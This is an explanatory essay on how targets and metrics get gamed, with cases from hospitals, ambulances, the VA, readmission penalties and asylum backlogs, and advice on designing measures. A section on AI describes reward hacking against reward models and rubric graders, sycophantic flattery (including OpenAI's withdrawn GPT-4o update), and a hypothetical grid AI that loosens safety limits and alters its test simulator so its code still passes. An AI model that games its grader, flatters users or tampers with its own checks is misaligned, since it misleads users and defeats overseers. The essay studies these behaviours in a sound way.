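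The national data are more consistent with the two hospital studies than they appear. The national survey didn't record whether diagnoses were correct, so doctors could have wrongly diagnosed more people with pneumonia while missing more real cases, though the two changes would have had to cancel out. The researchers also didn't know which hospitals were paid according to their scores. An earlier study of hospitals that were paid this way had found more unnecessary antibiotic use at those with higher scores. The four-hour rule therefore probably caused misdiagnosis at some hospitals, but the evidence doesn't show a nationwide surge.

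The standard-setting bodies nevertheless extended the four-hour limit to six hours and excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, while the Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped its time limit altogether. In *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), Wachter and colleagues warn against applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients without one. The rule was based on studies of what had helped people who turned out to have pneumonia, but a doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether to give antibiotics to someone who may have heart failure instead.

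The rule might have done less harm if hospitals had aimed for less than 100%. The researcher Mark Metersky suggested a goal of 75% to 80%, according to *A reality check for a widely used performance measure* in Today's Hospitalist. That would have left doctors time to investigate patients with unclear symptoms. Mistaken diagnoses can harm patients because antibiotics have side effects. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a study of 48 Michigan hospitals, found that 12% of patients treated for pneumonia did not meet the criteria for it. Those who took a full course of antibiotics had more side effects than the others in this misdiagnosed group.

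### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Neither state attached fines or bonuses to the rates, but a high death rate could damage a surgeon's reputation.

Both states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see things that a database doesn't record. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 sicker patients, of whom 10% die. The surgeon's death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon stops operating on the sicker patients, the rate falls to 1%. But if 20% of them die without surgery, total deaths among the 100 people rise from 2.8 to 4.8. Risk adjustment would correct the misleading fall in the surgeon's rate only as far as the database shows which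 patients are sicker.

Early studies of New York found large improvements in survival after bypass surgery, but they followed only people who had the operation, and surgeons can turn patients down. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also followed all older people who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons have little influence over who has a heart attack. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states from 1987 to 1994.

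Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, a sign of how ill they had been, fell by about 4% to 5%. Heart attack patients in general did not become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but all the increase was among people who had not been in hospital in the previous year.

Sicker heart attack patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, did worse. The share who returned with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a base of about 9%. Deaths in this group may also have risen, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Healthier patients did slightly better, and hospital spending rose for both groups.

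One benefit of publication was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that publication left patients worse off overall in the short run.

The study covers only the first few years, and surgeons may have improved later. Its conclusions also depend on the assumption that nothing else caused heart care in New York and Pennsylvania to change differently from care elsewhere. The results for sicker patients were similar when the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison. A survey of heart surgeons also supports the explanation, with 63% saying that publication had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

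### Did penalties for readmissions cost lives?

In October 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals where unusually many patients returned within 30 days of going home. The cuts first applied to patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum cut is now 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care.

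Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) reported in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that readmissions for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Much of the fall came after Congress passed the law in 2010 but before the first penalties. Hospitals could reduce readmissions by planning patients' care at home better, but also by discouraging patients who needed a bed from coming back.

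Part of the apparent fall came from a change in record-keeping. In early 2011, new billing standards allowed hospitals to list more diagnoses for each patient. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 heart failure patients return, exactly the number a formula predicts from their recorded diagnoses. If the hospital then lists more diagnoses for similar patients, the formula might predict 220, and the hospital would seem to have prevented 20 readmissions even though 200 patients still returned.

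*Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) estimated that giving hospitals room to list more diagnoses accounted for 48% of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions. After a further correction, readmissions for the penalised conditions had fallen no faster than in their comparison groups. The paper concluded that either the penalties had no effect, or they reduced readmissions at all hospitals by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested. The extra diagnoses may have been real illnesses that didn't fit on the old forms.

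A more serious dispute is whether the programme increased deaths. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality Outcomes in Heart Failure* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018) studied about 115,000 Medicare patients. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% after the penalties began, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. If the penalties had caused the entire change, they would have prevented 16 readmissions and caused 14 deaths per 1,000 patients.

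But this was a before-and-after comparison, and deaths after discharge were already rising before the programme began. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) allowed for that trend in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, which covered about eight million hospital stays. They still found that deaths after discharge for heart failure rose by an extra 0.25 percentage points once the penalties began. The increase was mainly among patients who died without returning to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping out people who needed to come back.

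The extra deaths largely disappeared when Wadhera and colleagues counted from admission instead of discharge. Over 45 days from admission, they found no significant increase in deaths linked to the penalties. Deaths after discharge can rise even when total deaths don't. Suppose 40 of 1,000 heart failure patients used to die in hospital and 80 soon after leaving. If ten of those 40 now survive until discharge but then die at home, deaths after discharge rise to 90 while the total stays at 120.

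The penalties probably reduced readmissions by less than Medicare's figures suggested, and it remains unclear whether they caused any deaths. Some accounts present the programme as a target that killed people, which is more than the evidence shows. The studies also found no fall in heart failure deaths that could offset the possible harm, so the programme is a poor example of success too.

### Shorter queues that moved elsewhere

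A target for one queue can lengthen another, as the multitask model predicts. At one large English hospital, the eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff reports of harmful incidents showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, according to a parliamentary committee cited by Bevan and Hood, who think the true number was probably higher.

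Family doctors in England had a target to see patients within 48 hours. Some practices met it by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. This made their waiting times look excellent, but patients could not book a visit for the following week.

In December 2022 the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to clear a backlog of older asylum claims by the end of 2023. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, hired more caseworkers and simplified its procedures. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell from about 175,000 in June 2023 to about 91,000 at the end of 2024.

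Some claims left the backlog because the Home Office treated them as withdrawn, for example when applicants missed an interview. It recorded about 17,000 withdrawals in the year to September 2023, around four times as many as the year before. Some of these applicants had probably left the country or lost interest, but others may have missed a letter.

The quality of decisions also fell. In the Home Office's checks, the share of sampled decisions that met its standard dropped from 72% in 2022–23 to 52% in 2023–24. The Refugee Council, a charity, found in a 2025 analysis of official figures that asylum appeals awaiting a hearing had risen from about 7,000 at the start of 2023 to about 42,000 at the end of 2024. This increase is equivalent to about 40% of the fall in the first queue, and one appeal can cover several members of a family.

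Appeals would have risen even if every refusal had been correct, because officials decided more claims and refused a larger share of them. But around half of the appeals that judges decided succeeded, which suggests that many people had waited in a second queue for the answer they should have received the first time.

AI was not responsible for this drop in quality. In 2024, the Home Office tested two AI tools for asylum caseworkers, one to summarise interviews and the other to search for information about applicants' countries. In a 2025 evaluation, it estimated that the summary tool saved 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. An official who relied on a faulty summary could clear a case sooner but add another person to the appeal queue. To judge such a tool, the Home Office would need to measure how long people wait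 for a correct final decision, including any appeal.

### What separated the targets that helped

The table sorts the main cases by how people responded to each target.

| Target or published measure | Main response | What happened to people | How the gap came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care within four hours | Faster care near the limit | Fewer deaths, more admissions | Waiting times linked to death records |
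| Ambulances within eight minutes | Some false times alongside faster responses | Effect on survival unclear | A spike just under eight minutes |
| VA appointments within 14 days | False dates and unofficial lists | Long waits, including 28 clinically significant delays | Whistleblowers and patients' files |
| Antibiotics within four hours | Treatment before the diagnosis was clear | More misdiagnosis at some hospitals | Patients' final diagnoses |
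| Surgeons' death rates | Choosing healthier patients | Worse results for sicker patients | Following all heart attack patients |
| Readmissions within 30 days | More recorded illnesses, some fewer readmissions | Effect on deaths disputed | A change in billing standards |
| New eye appointments | Delaying follow-up care | At least 25 people lost their sight | Staff reports of harm |
| First decisions on asylum | Hurried decisions and more withdrawals | More people waiting for appeals | Quality checks and court figures |

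The size of the reward or penalty doesn't distinguish good targets from bad ones. The four-hour limit probably saved lives, although English hospital managers could lose their jobs for missing it. Many surgeons in New York turned away sicker patients even though only their reputations were at risk. The ambulance target had little visible effect until managers' careers depended on it, so removing the consequences may also remove the benefit.

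It mattered more whether the measured step helped people by itself. Reaching a doctor sooner helps many emergency patients, including some whose illness nobody has recognised yet. Giving antibiotics sooner helps only patients with an infection, whom doctors had to identify before the deadline. A first asylum decision helps the applicant only if it is right or a court quickly corrects it.

Targets also did less harm when staff had little control over which patients were counted. Emergency departments had to count nearly everyone who came in, and keeping patients outside in ambulances was an awkward way to avoid counting them. Surgeons could keep patients out of their results simply by declining to operate. The antibiotic measure covered only patients with a pneumonia diagnosis, so a doctor who gave that diagnosis too readily could add quickly treated patients to the hospital's score.

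False records were most common where the people under pressure to meet a target entered the results themselves and nobody checked them. In Phoenix, a scheduler could erase a three-month wait from the record by typing a different date. Emergency departments also recorded their own times, but software showed each patient's wait to the whole team, which probably made false entries harder to hide.

Staff also need a realistic way to meet the target honestly. English hospitals could bring in more doctors, order tests earlier and move patients to a ward, but a VA scheduler with no free appointments for three months could do none of those things. More pressure on that scheduler would shorten the recorded wait without adding any appointments.

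None of these features guarantees that a target will help. The four-hour limit had most of them, but hospitals still cancelled operations and admitted people who may not have needed a bed. The limit's effect on survival became clear only because researchers could link each visit to national death records, which hospital managers could not change. Gruber and colleagues published their results about 15 years after the target took full effect.

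## When an AI system is trained or judged on the measure

Software can try far more ways to raise a score than a hospital manager can, and for much less money. An automated search also keeps any method that raises the score, including falsifying records, which a nurse may refuse to do.

Software can also change the people whose answers make up the measure. A chatbot that flatters its users may alter what they think a good answer is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions shift its user's preferences, and found that optimizing the measure further could leave the user worse off. A test on old data would miss this, because recorded preferences can't change.

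### How training on human ratings works

Suppose the benefits office's vendor wants its phone agent to give answers that callers find helpful. The agent writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The vendor collects thousands of these choices.

Asking people to judge every answer during training would take too long, so the vendor uses the choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would pick. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard formula is

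Pr(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%.

The agent then answers many new questions, and after each batch the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, called best-of-*n*, leaves the agent unchanged. The agent writes *n* answers, and the caller gets the highest-scoring one.

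The score can rise without any benefit to callers, either because the reward model mispredicts people's choices or because people choose answers that don't help them. A more accurate reward model can fix only the first problem.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from reward models' wrong predictions. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, then used the smaller models to train GPT-3 models and select among their answers.

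The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. For best-of-*n*, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* is how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, α is how much selection helps at first, and β is how quickly the harm builds. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

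| Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from ten answers gives most of the possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 gives less than choosing from ten. In the experiments, larger reward models and more data raised the peak. The size of the model that wrote the answers had little effect on when the decline began, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

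These were early, weak models, but the problem has persisted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a much larger model supplying the gold score. They varied the number of comparisons *M* used to train the reward model from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(ln *M*), which rises by only about 40% when *M* increases 500-fold. For the smallest reward models, ln *M* fitted just as well. Under either formula, each extra comparison helps less than the one before.

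Developers can also collect fresh ratings and train a new reward model partway through training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that *k* rounds of retraining add a benefit proportional to ln *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also concludes that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains, and that the problem appears under all the main training methods.

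An imperfect reward model doesn't always reduce the quality of the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so using it to select answers does no harm. Errors in scoring the best answers matter most, as the results on heavy-tailed errors suggest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that a reward model can misjudge most answers and still work well under fairly strong optimisation, provided it ranks the top 10% correctly. A reward model that reverses the order of the best answers may look acceptable at first, but quality collapses as optimisation continues.

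### When AI does the grading

Developers also train models with AI graders, which check each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. For a medical question, one criterion might be "warns about use in pregnancy". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a cheap grader or a more accurate one. A panel of three leading AI models then checked the results.

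With the less accurate grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Early in the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. Often the grader had given credit when only one of a criterion's two requirements was met. Models two and four times as large showed the same pattern. With the more accurate grader, the panel rejected 15% to 21%, and the share did not grow.

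But accurate grading didn't make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

| Quality of medical answers, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
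| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the caseworker who puts less effort into checking claims because of a bonus for quick answers. The evidence is limited because the judges were AI models and the researchers ran each version of the training only once.

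A legal example is easier to check because the questions had correct answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a model on 320 questions before and after training. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on four, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A client who judged the model by how much it sounded like a lawyer would have thought it had improved.

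Similar tricks appear when software searches for better instructions for a model without changing the model itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes one change to a model's instructions that raised a score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the grader's wording but was no more precise at identifying defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that the search found the grader's sensitivity to keywords without anyone directing it there, because copying words was an easier way to raise the score than identifying the defects correctly.

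### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them, and OpenAI also saw that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call agreeing with or praising the user too much *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

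Small changes can add up to this. In an invented example, a user asks about quitting a job that afternoon, and the model can answer frankly or flatter the user.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and the flattering one scores 6, but users rate the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If a change puts 20% of the weight on users' ratings, the frank answer still scores higher. Two such changes together put the flattering answer ahead, although a developer who tested each one separately would have found no problem with this question.

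Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm their suspicion. ImpactBench, which scores flattery as harmful, appeared 18 months later. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

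The users' reactions were weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well on a test that counts them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible but preliminary, since OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the new feedback signal.

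### What flattery does to the people who rate it

The flattery experiment described earlier was one of three by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested how often AI models side with users who seem to be in the wrong, using 2,000 posts from a website where people describe a conflict and ask others to judge them. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in every post chosen. On average, 11 leading models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

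Three experiments randomly assigned people to get a flattering or non-flattering reply about a conflict. In two, people imagined being someone whom a community had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, with flattery | Willingness to repair the relationship, with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
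| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that people rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher for quality in both the first experiment and the live chat.

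The imagined conflicts give the clearest evidence of worse judgement, because outsiders had agreed that the person was at fault. In the live chats nobody knew who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident. The experiments also measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later apologised.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They gave neutral or mildly supportive replies the highest ratings for quality, and rated both critical and flattering ones lower. Training on such ratings might therefore stop short of the most extreme flattery. This is only partly reassuring, because the flattering AI in the live chats agreed with users about as often as ordinary commercial models did.

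*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. The flattering one was the first choice of 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. Many said it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that released only the most popular version would give the flattering AI to the 45.4% who preferred another.

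The same researchers found that flattering AI reduced people's satisfaction with their social interactions. One possible explanation is that it makes people think worse of whoever they are in conflict with. But in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more, or make them less likely to consider that person's point of view, than one with a neutral AI did. Flattery may therefore do harm in some other way, or only after repeated use.

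### Time spent as a measure of benefit

Companies can also judge a product by engagement, such as how often and how long people use it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes a 2012 Google blog post about YouTube: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says that rewarding watch time favoured conspiracy theories, because people who believed the rest of the media was lying kept watching. This is one insider's account and doesn't show how large the effect was.

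Time spent does provide some information. People who could easily stop using a product but don't must get something from it, and a sudden drop in use can reveal a fault. But use can be a poor measure of benefit, as it was for the college students who used TikTok while preferring that nobody had it.

Time spent is an especially poor measure for a chatbot, because a good answer often ends the conversation. Suppose two chatbots each get 100 people a day asking how to appeal against a benefits decision. If one takes two minutes to tell each person and the other takes ten, people spend 200 minutes a day on the faster one and 1,000 on the slower one, so the slower one is counted as five times as beneficial.

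Counting return visits does not penalise quick answers, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, or to one that answered wrongly the first time.

OpenAI says its training rewards answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules for how models should behave, and that users like. Before a release, it also tests the model on small groups of users and looks at "usage patterns", among other things. A company can therefore leave engagement out of training and still let it influence which model gets released.

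Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery because it keeps people coming back. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its update suggests that reputation and safety concerns can outweigh the benefit of repeat use, at least when the flattery is obvious. A slight increase in flattery that made people return more often would be much less likely to cause complaints.

### Tracking how much staff use AI

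Employers who judge staff by how much AI they use have a similar problem. AI use costs the employer money and helps only if the work improves or takes less time. If the benefits office ranked caseworkers by the number of AI requests they made, a caseworker who had the same file summarised ten times would score ten times as high as a colleague who had it summarised once, even though the nine extra summaries would do nothing for claimants.

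Staff may go to great lengths to raise a number like this, as they did at the US bank Wells Fargo. Thomas and Uminsky write that the bank treated cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, as a sign of lasting relationships. Under intense pressure to increase it, staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Inflating AI use would be easier, because no customer would receive an account they hadn't asked for.

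When a target is set for the amount of finished work, the count is harder to inflate if someone has to accept each piece. That check can weaken under pressure, as it did at a software company that told its engineers to double their pull requests.

### Why a more capable system may need a better measure

So far, the worst result has been poor answers or bad advice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines what would happen if a system could find the best possible way to raise its score. In one of its examples, a power company rewards an AI system for keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

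The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but a more capable system might find others. The paper's main theorem concerns how much a proxy must convey about what people want if such a system is to stay safe. Under the theorem's assumptions, the minimum number of bits is

(1 ÷ *p*) × [*v* log₂(*v* ÷ *ε*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*) ÷ (1 − *ε*))]

Here *v* is the lowest acceptable value of the result, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. *ε* is roughly the value people would get if the system pursued a goal unrelated to theirs, plus an allowance for how much that value varies. *p* is the chance that a fully informed system could bring about the single most reachable outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy has to identify something like a billion good outcomes for the system to be able to reach one.

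The minimum depends heavily on the inputs. If *v* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.01 and *p* is one in a billion, it is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which would fit easily on a phone. The researchers expect a far larger number because they think describing even one safe outcome, including all the data and logs the system will encounter, might take terabytes. They conclude that no developer could supply enough information.

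The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- People fix the objective before the system learns about its surroundings, and never correct it.
- The objective scores only outcomes, so it can't forbid an action such as altering the simulator.
- The system knows how the world works and finds the plan that scores highest.
- Pursuing an unrelated goal would be much worse for people than acting at random.
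- Which outcomes the system can reach has nothing to do with which ones people want.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since people who want to avoid one blackout want to avoid similar ones. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The researchers argue that the required information would still be enormous, but they assume all the outcomes in a group are equally reachable in every situation.

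A less capable system can do better with the same limited information, which is Goldilocks' law, described earlier. In the proof, "less capable" means that a penalty keeps the system's behaviour close to a harmless starting point. Developers do something similar when they stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from its original version. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty worked much like stopping early and did not noticeably improve the gold score for a given amount of change in the model.

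The theorem gives no date or probability for a catastrophe, and no level of capability at which harm would begin. Developers usually stop training and release a model that no longer changes, and the researchers say that such a model isn't explicitly maximising its training objective. They leave open whether it might still behave as if it were. They also leave open how far people could reduce the danger by correcting the objective as they watch the system work, because the theorem assumes that no one corrects it.

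## Designing a measure that keeps tracking benefit

A ministry can correct its objective over time by watching what happens to claimants and changing what it rewards. To do that, it needs a measure it can still trust after a year in which staff worked to raise it and software was optimized to do the same. The table lists the steps for designing such a measure, in order.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
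|---|---|---|
| Write down the outcome and how AI should lead to it | Raising a number that helps nobody | Staff time, and arguments about aims |
| Fix the clock, the denominator and the exclusions | Changing what counts after seeing the results | Living with rules that turn out badly |
| Choose one main measure and a few guardrails | Damage to work that nobody measures | Larger studies, and some good changes rejected |
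| Keep a comparison group without the AI | Crediting AI with other changes | Some people miss a better service |
| Have outsiders audit a random sample | False or flattering records | Auditors' pay |
| Limit the pressure on the measure | Loopholes that only a hard search finds | Some real improvement |
| Decide in advance when to retire it | Rewarding a number that has lost its meaning | A break in the records |

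### Deciding what to count

The ministry should start by listing the steps between a claimant's phone call and a paid rent bill, because each one suggests something to check. Thomas and Uminsky recommend involving the people whom a measure will affect and collecting their accounts alongside the numbers. A few conversations might reveal that claimants fear a wrong refusal more than a slow answer. The evidence for this approach comes mainly from projects that went wrong, such as one that sped up X-ray reports but left patients in the same queue for a scan.

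Definitions should be settled early because a small change can look like progress. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer households buy food, publishes the share of benefits that states pay wrongly. In 2012 officials raised the smallest error that counts from $25 to $50, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General. A $40 overpayment counted as an error in 2011 but not in 2012. The programme reported its lowest error rate ever in 2013, and the new threshold would have lowered the rate even if payments had become no more accurate. In 2014 Congress wrote a threshold into law and tied later increases to food costs. If the ministry has to change a definition, it can limit the damage by publishing results under both the old and new definitions for a year.

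### Choosing the main measure and its guardrails

Evictions matter more to claimants than repeat calls do, but few callers lose their homes in any month, so a small trial of evictions would mostly measure luck. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, express the trade-off as

quality of a proxy = alignment ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ real variation)

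Alignment is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect in one experiment, and real variation is the variance of the true effects across experiments.

The best proxy depends on the size of the trial. Suppose evictions have an alignment of 0.9 but eight times as much noise as real variation. Their quality is 0.9 ÷ √(1 + 8) = 0.30. Repeat calls, with an alignment of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.44, have a higher quality of 0.50. In a trial 16 times as large, the noise shrinks to a sixteenth, and evictions become the better proxy, with a quality of 0.73 compared with 0.59 for repeat calls.

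Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 past experiments with an online recommendation system. Their weighted combination of three measures scored 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single measure. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) also uses past experiments to predict a new change's long-term effect from its early results. Such methods work only if new experiments resemble old ones. *Evaluating for the long term* gives the example of a company that finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity after seven days rises but may no longer predict activity after 60.

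A benefits office has too few past experiments for any of this, so it should choose a main measure close to the outcome and add guardrails, which are other measures that people watch for damage while they improve the main one. At Spotify, a team trying to get people to play more music might use podcast minutes as a guardrail, since the extra music could replace podcasts. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that the team must show that the guardrail has not fallen by more than a margin it chose beforehand. Finding no statistically significant drop isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a large drop.

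Adding guardrails makes a good change more likely to fail, without making a useless one more likely to pass, because a change has to pass every test. If a main measure and three guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing when the change is good, and the results are independent, all four will pass only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising each test's chance to 95% restores the overall chance to about 80%, but takes roughly 75% more people. Schultzberg and colleagues support their rule with proofs and simulations about error rates. These are good evidence that the rule limits mistaken decisions, but they don't show whether listeners end up better off.

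### Keeping some people without the AI

Online companies often keep a *holdback group*, a random set of users who don't get a new feature even after everyone else has it. The best argument for this is that effects occasionally reverse over time. *Evaluating for the long term* describes how Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdback group after three months.

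Most changes don't behave like this. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. A long holdback is therefore most useful when there is reason to expect slow effects, such as students forgetting what they learned or callers losing trust. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies often run long holdbacks and end them without learning anything. It recommends starting one only with a clear question.

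Contact between the groups can distort the comparison. If a company withholds a new way of messaging friends from 10% of users, about a tenth of everyone else's friends can't use it. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) gives a formula by which a small experiment would then detect only about 90% of the effect of giving everyone the feature.

The benefits office has a similar problem if it sends a random tenth of callers straight to staff. Those callers also benefit from the AI agent, because it shortens the queue for staff. Comparing them with other callers would miss that gain. The ministry could measure it by leaving a few randomly chosen offices without the agent.

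### Who checks the checkers

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. In a trial with 473 factories, the researchers changed the audit rules for a random half. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and an independent agency repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

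False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers measured the pollution itself as well as the reports. But they introduced all the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most.

The US food aid programme shows that random sampling alone can't keep auditors honest. States review about 50,000 randomly chosen cases a year, and federal staff recheck about half of them, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. States used to earn bonuses for accuracy and paid penalties for inaccuracy, so the state employees reviewing cases were looking for errors that could cost their own state money.

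The inspector general visited eight states and found that all of them had used consultants or committees to shrink errors before reporting them. In one case, a household had received $164 too much. On a consultant's advice, the state averaged the household's child support over a longer period and asked about childcare costs that the household had never reported, which reduced the recorded error to $84. Reviewers did not search this hard when a case looked correct, so the extra work pushed the reported error rate down.

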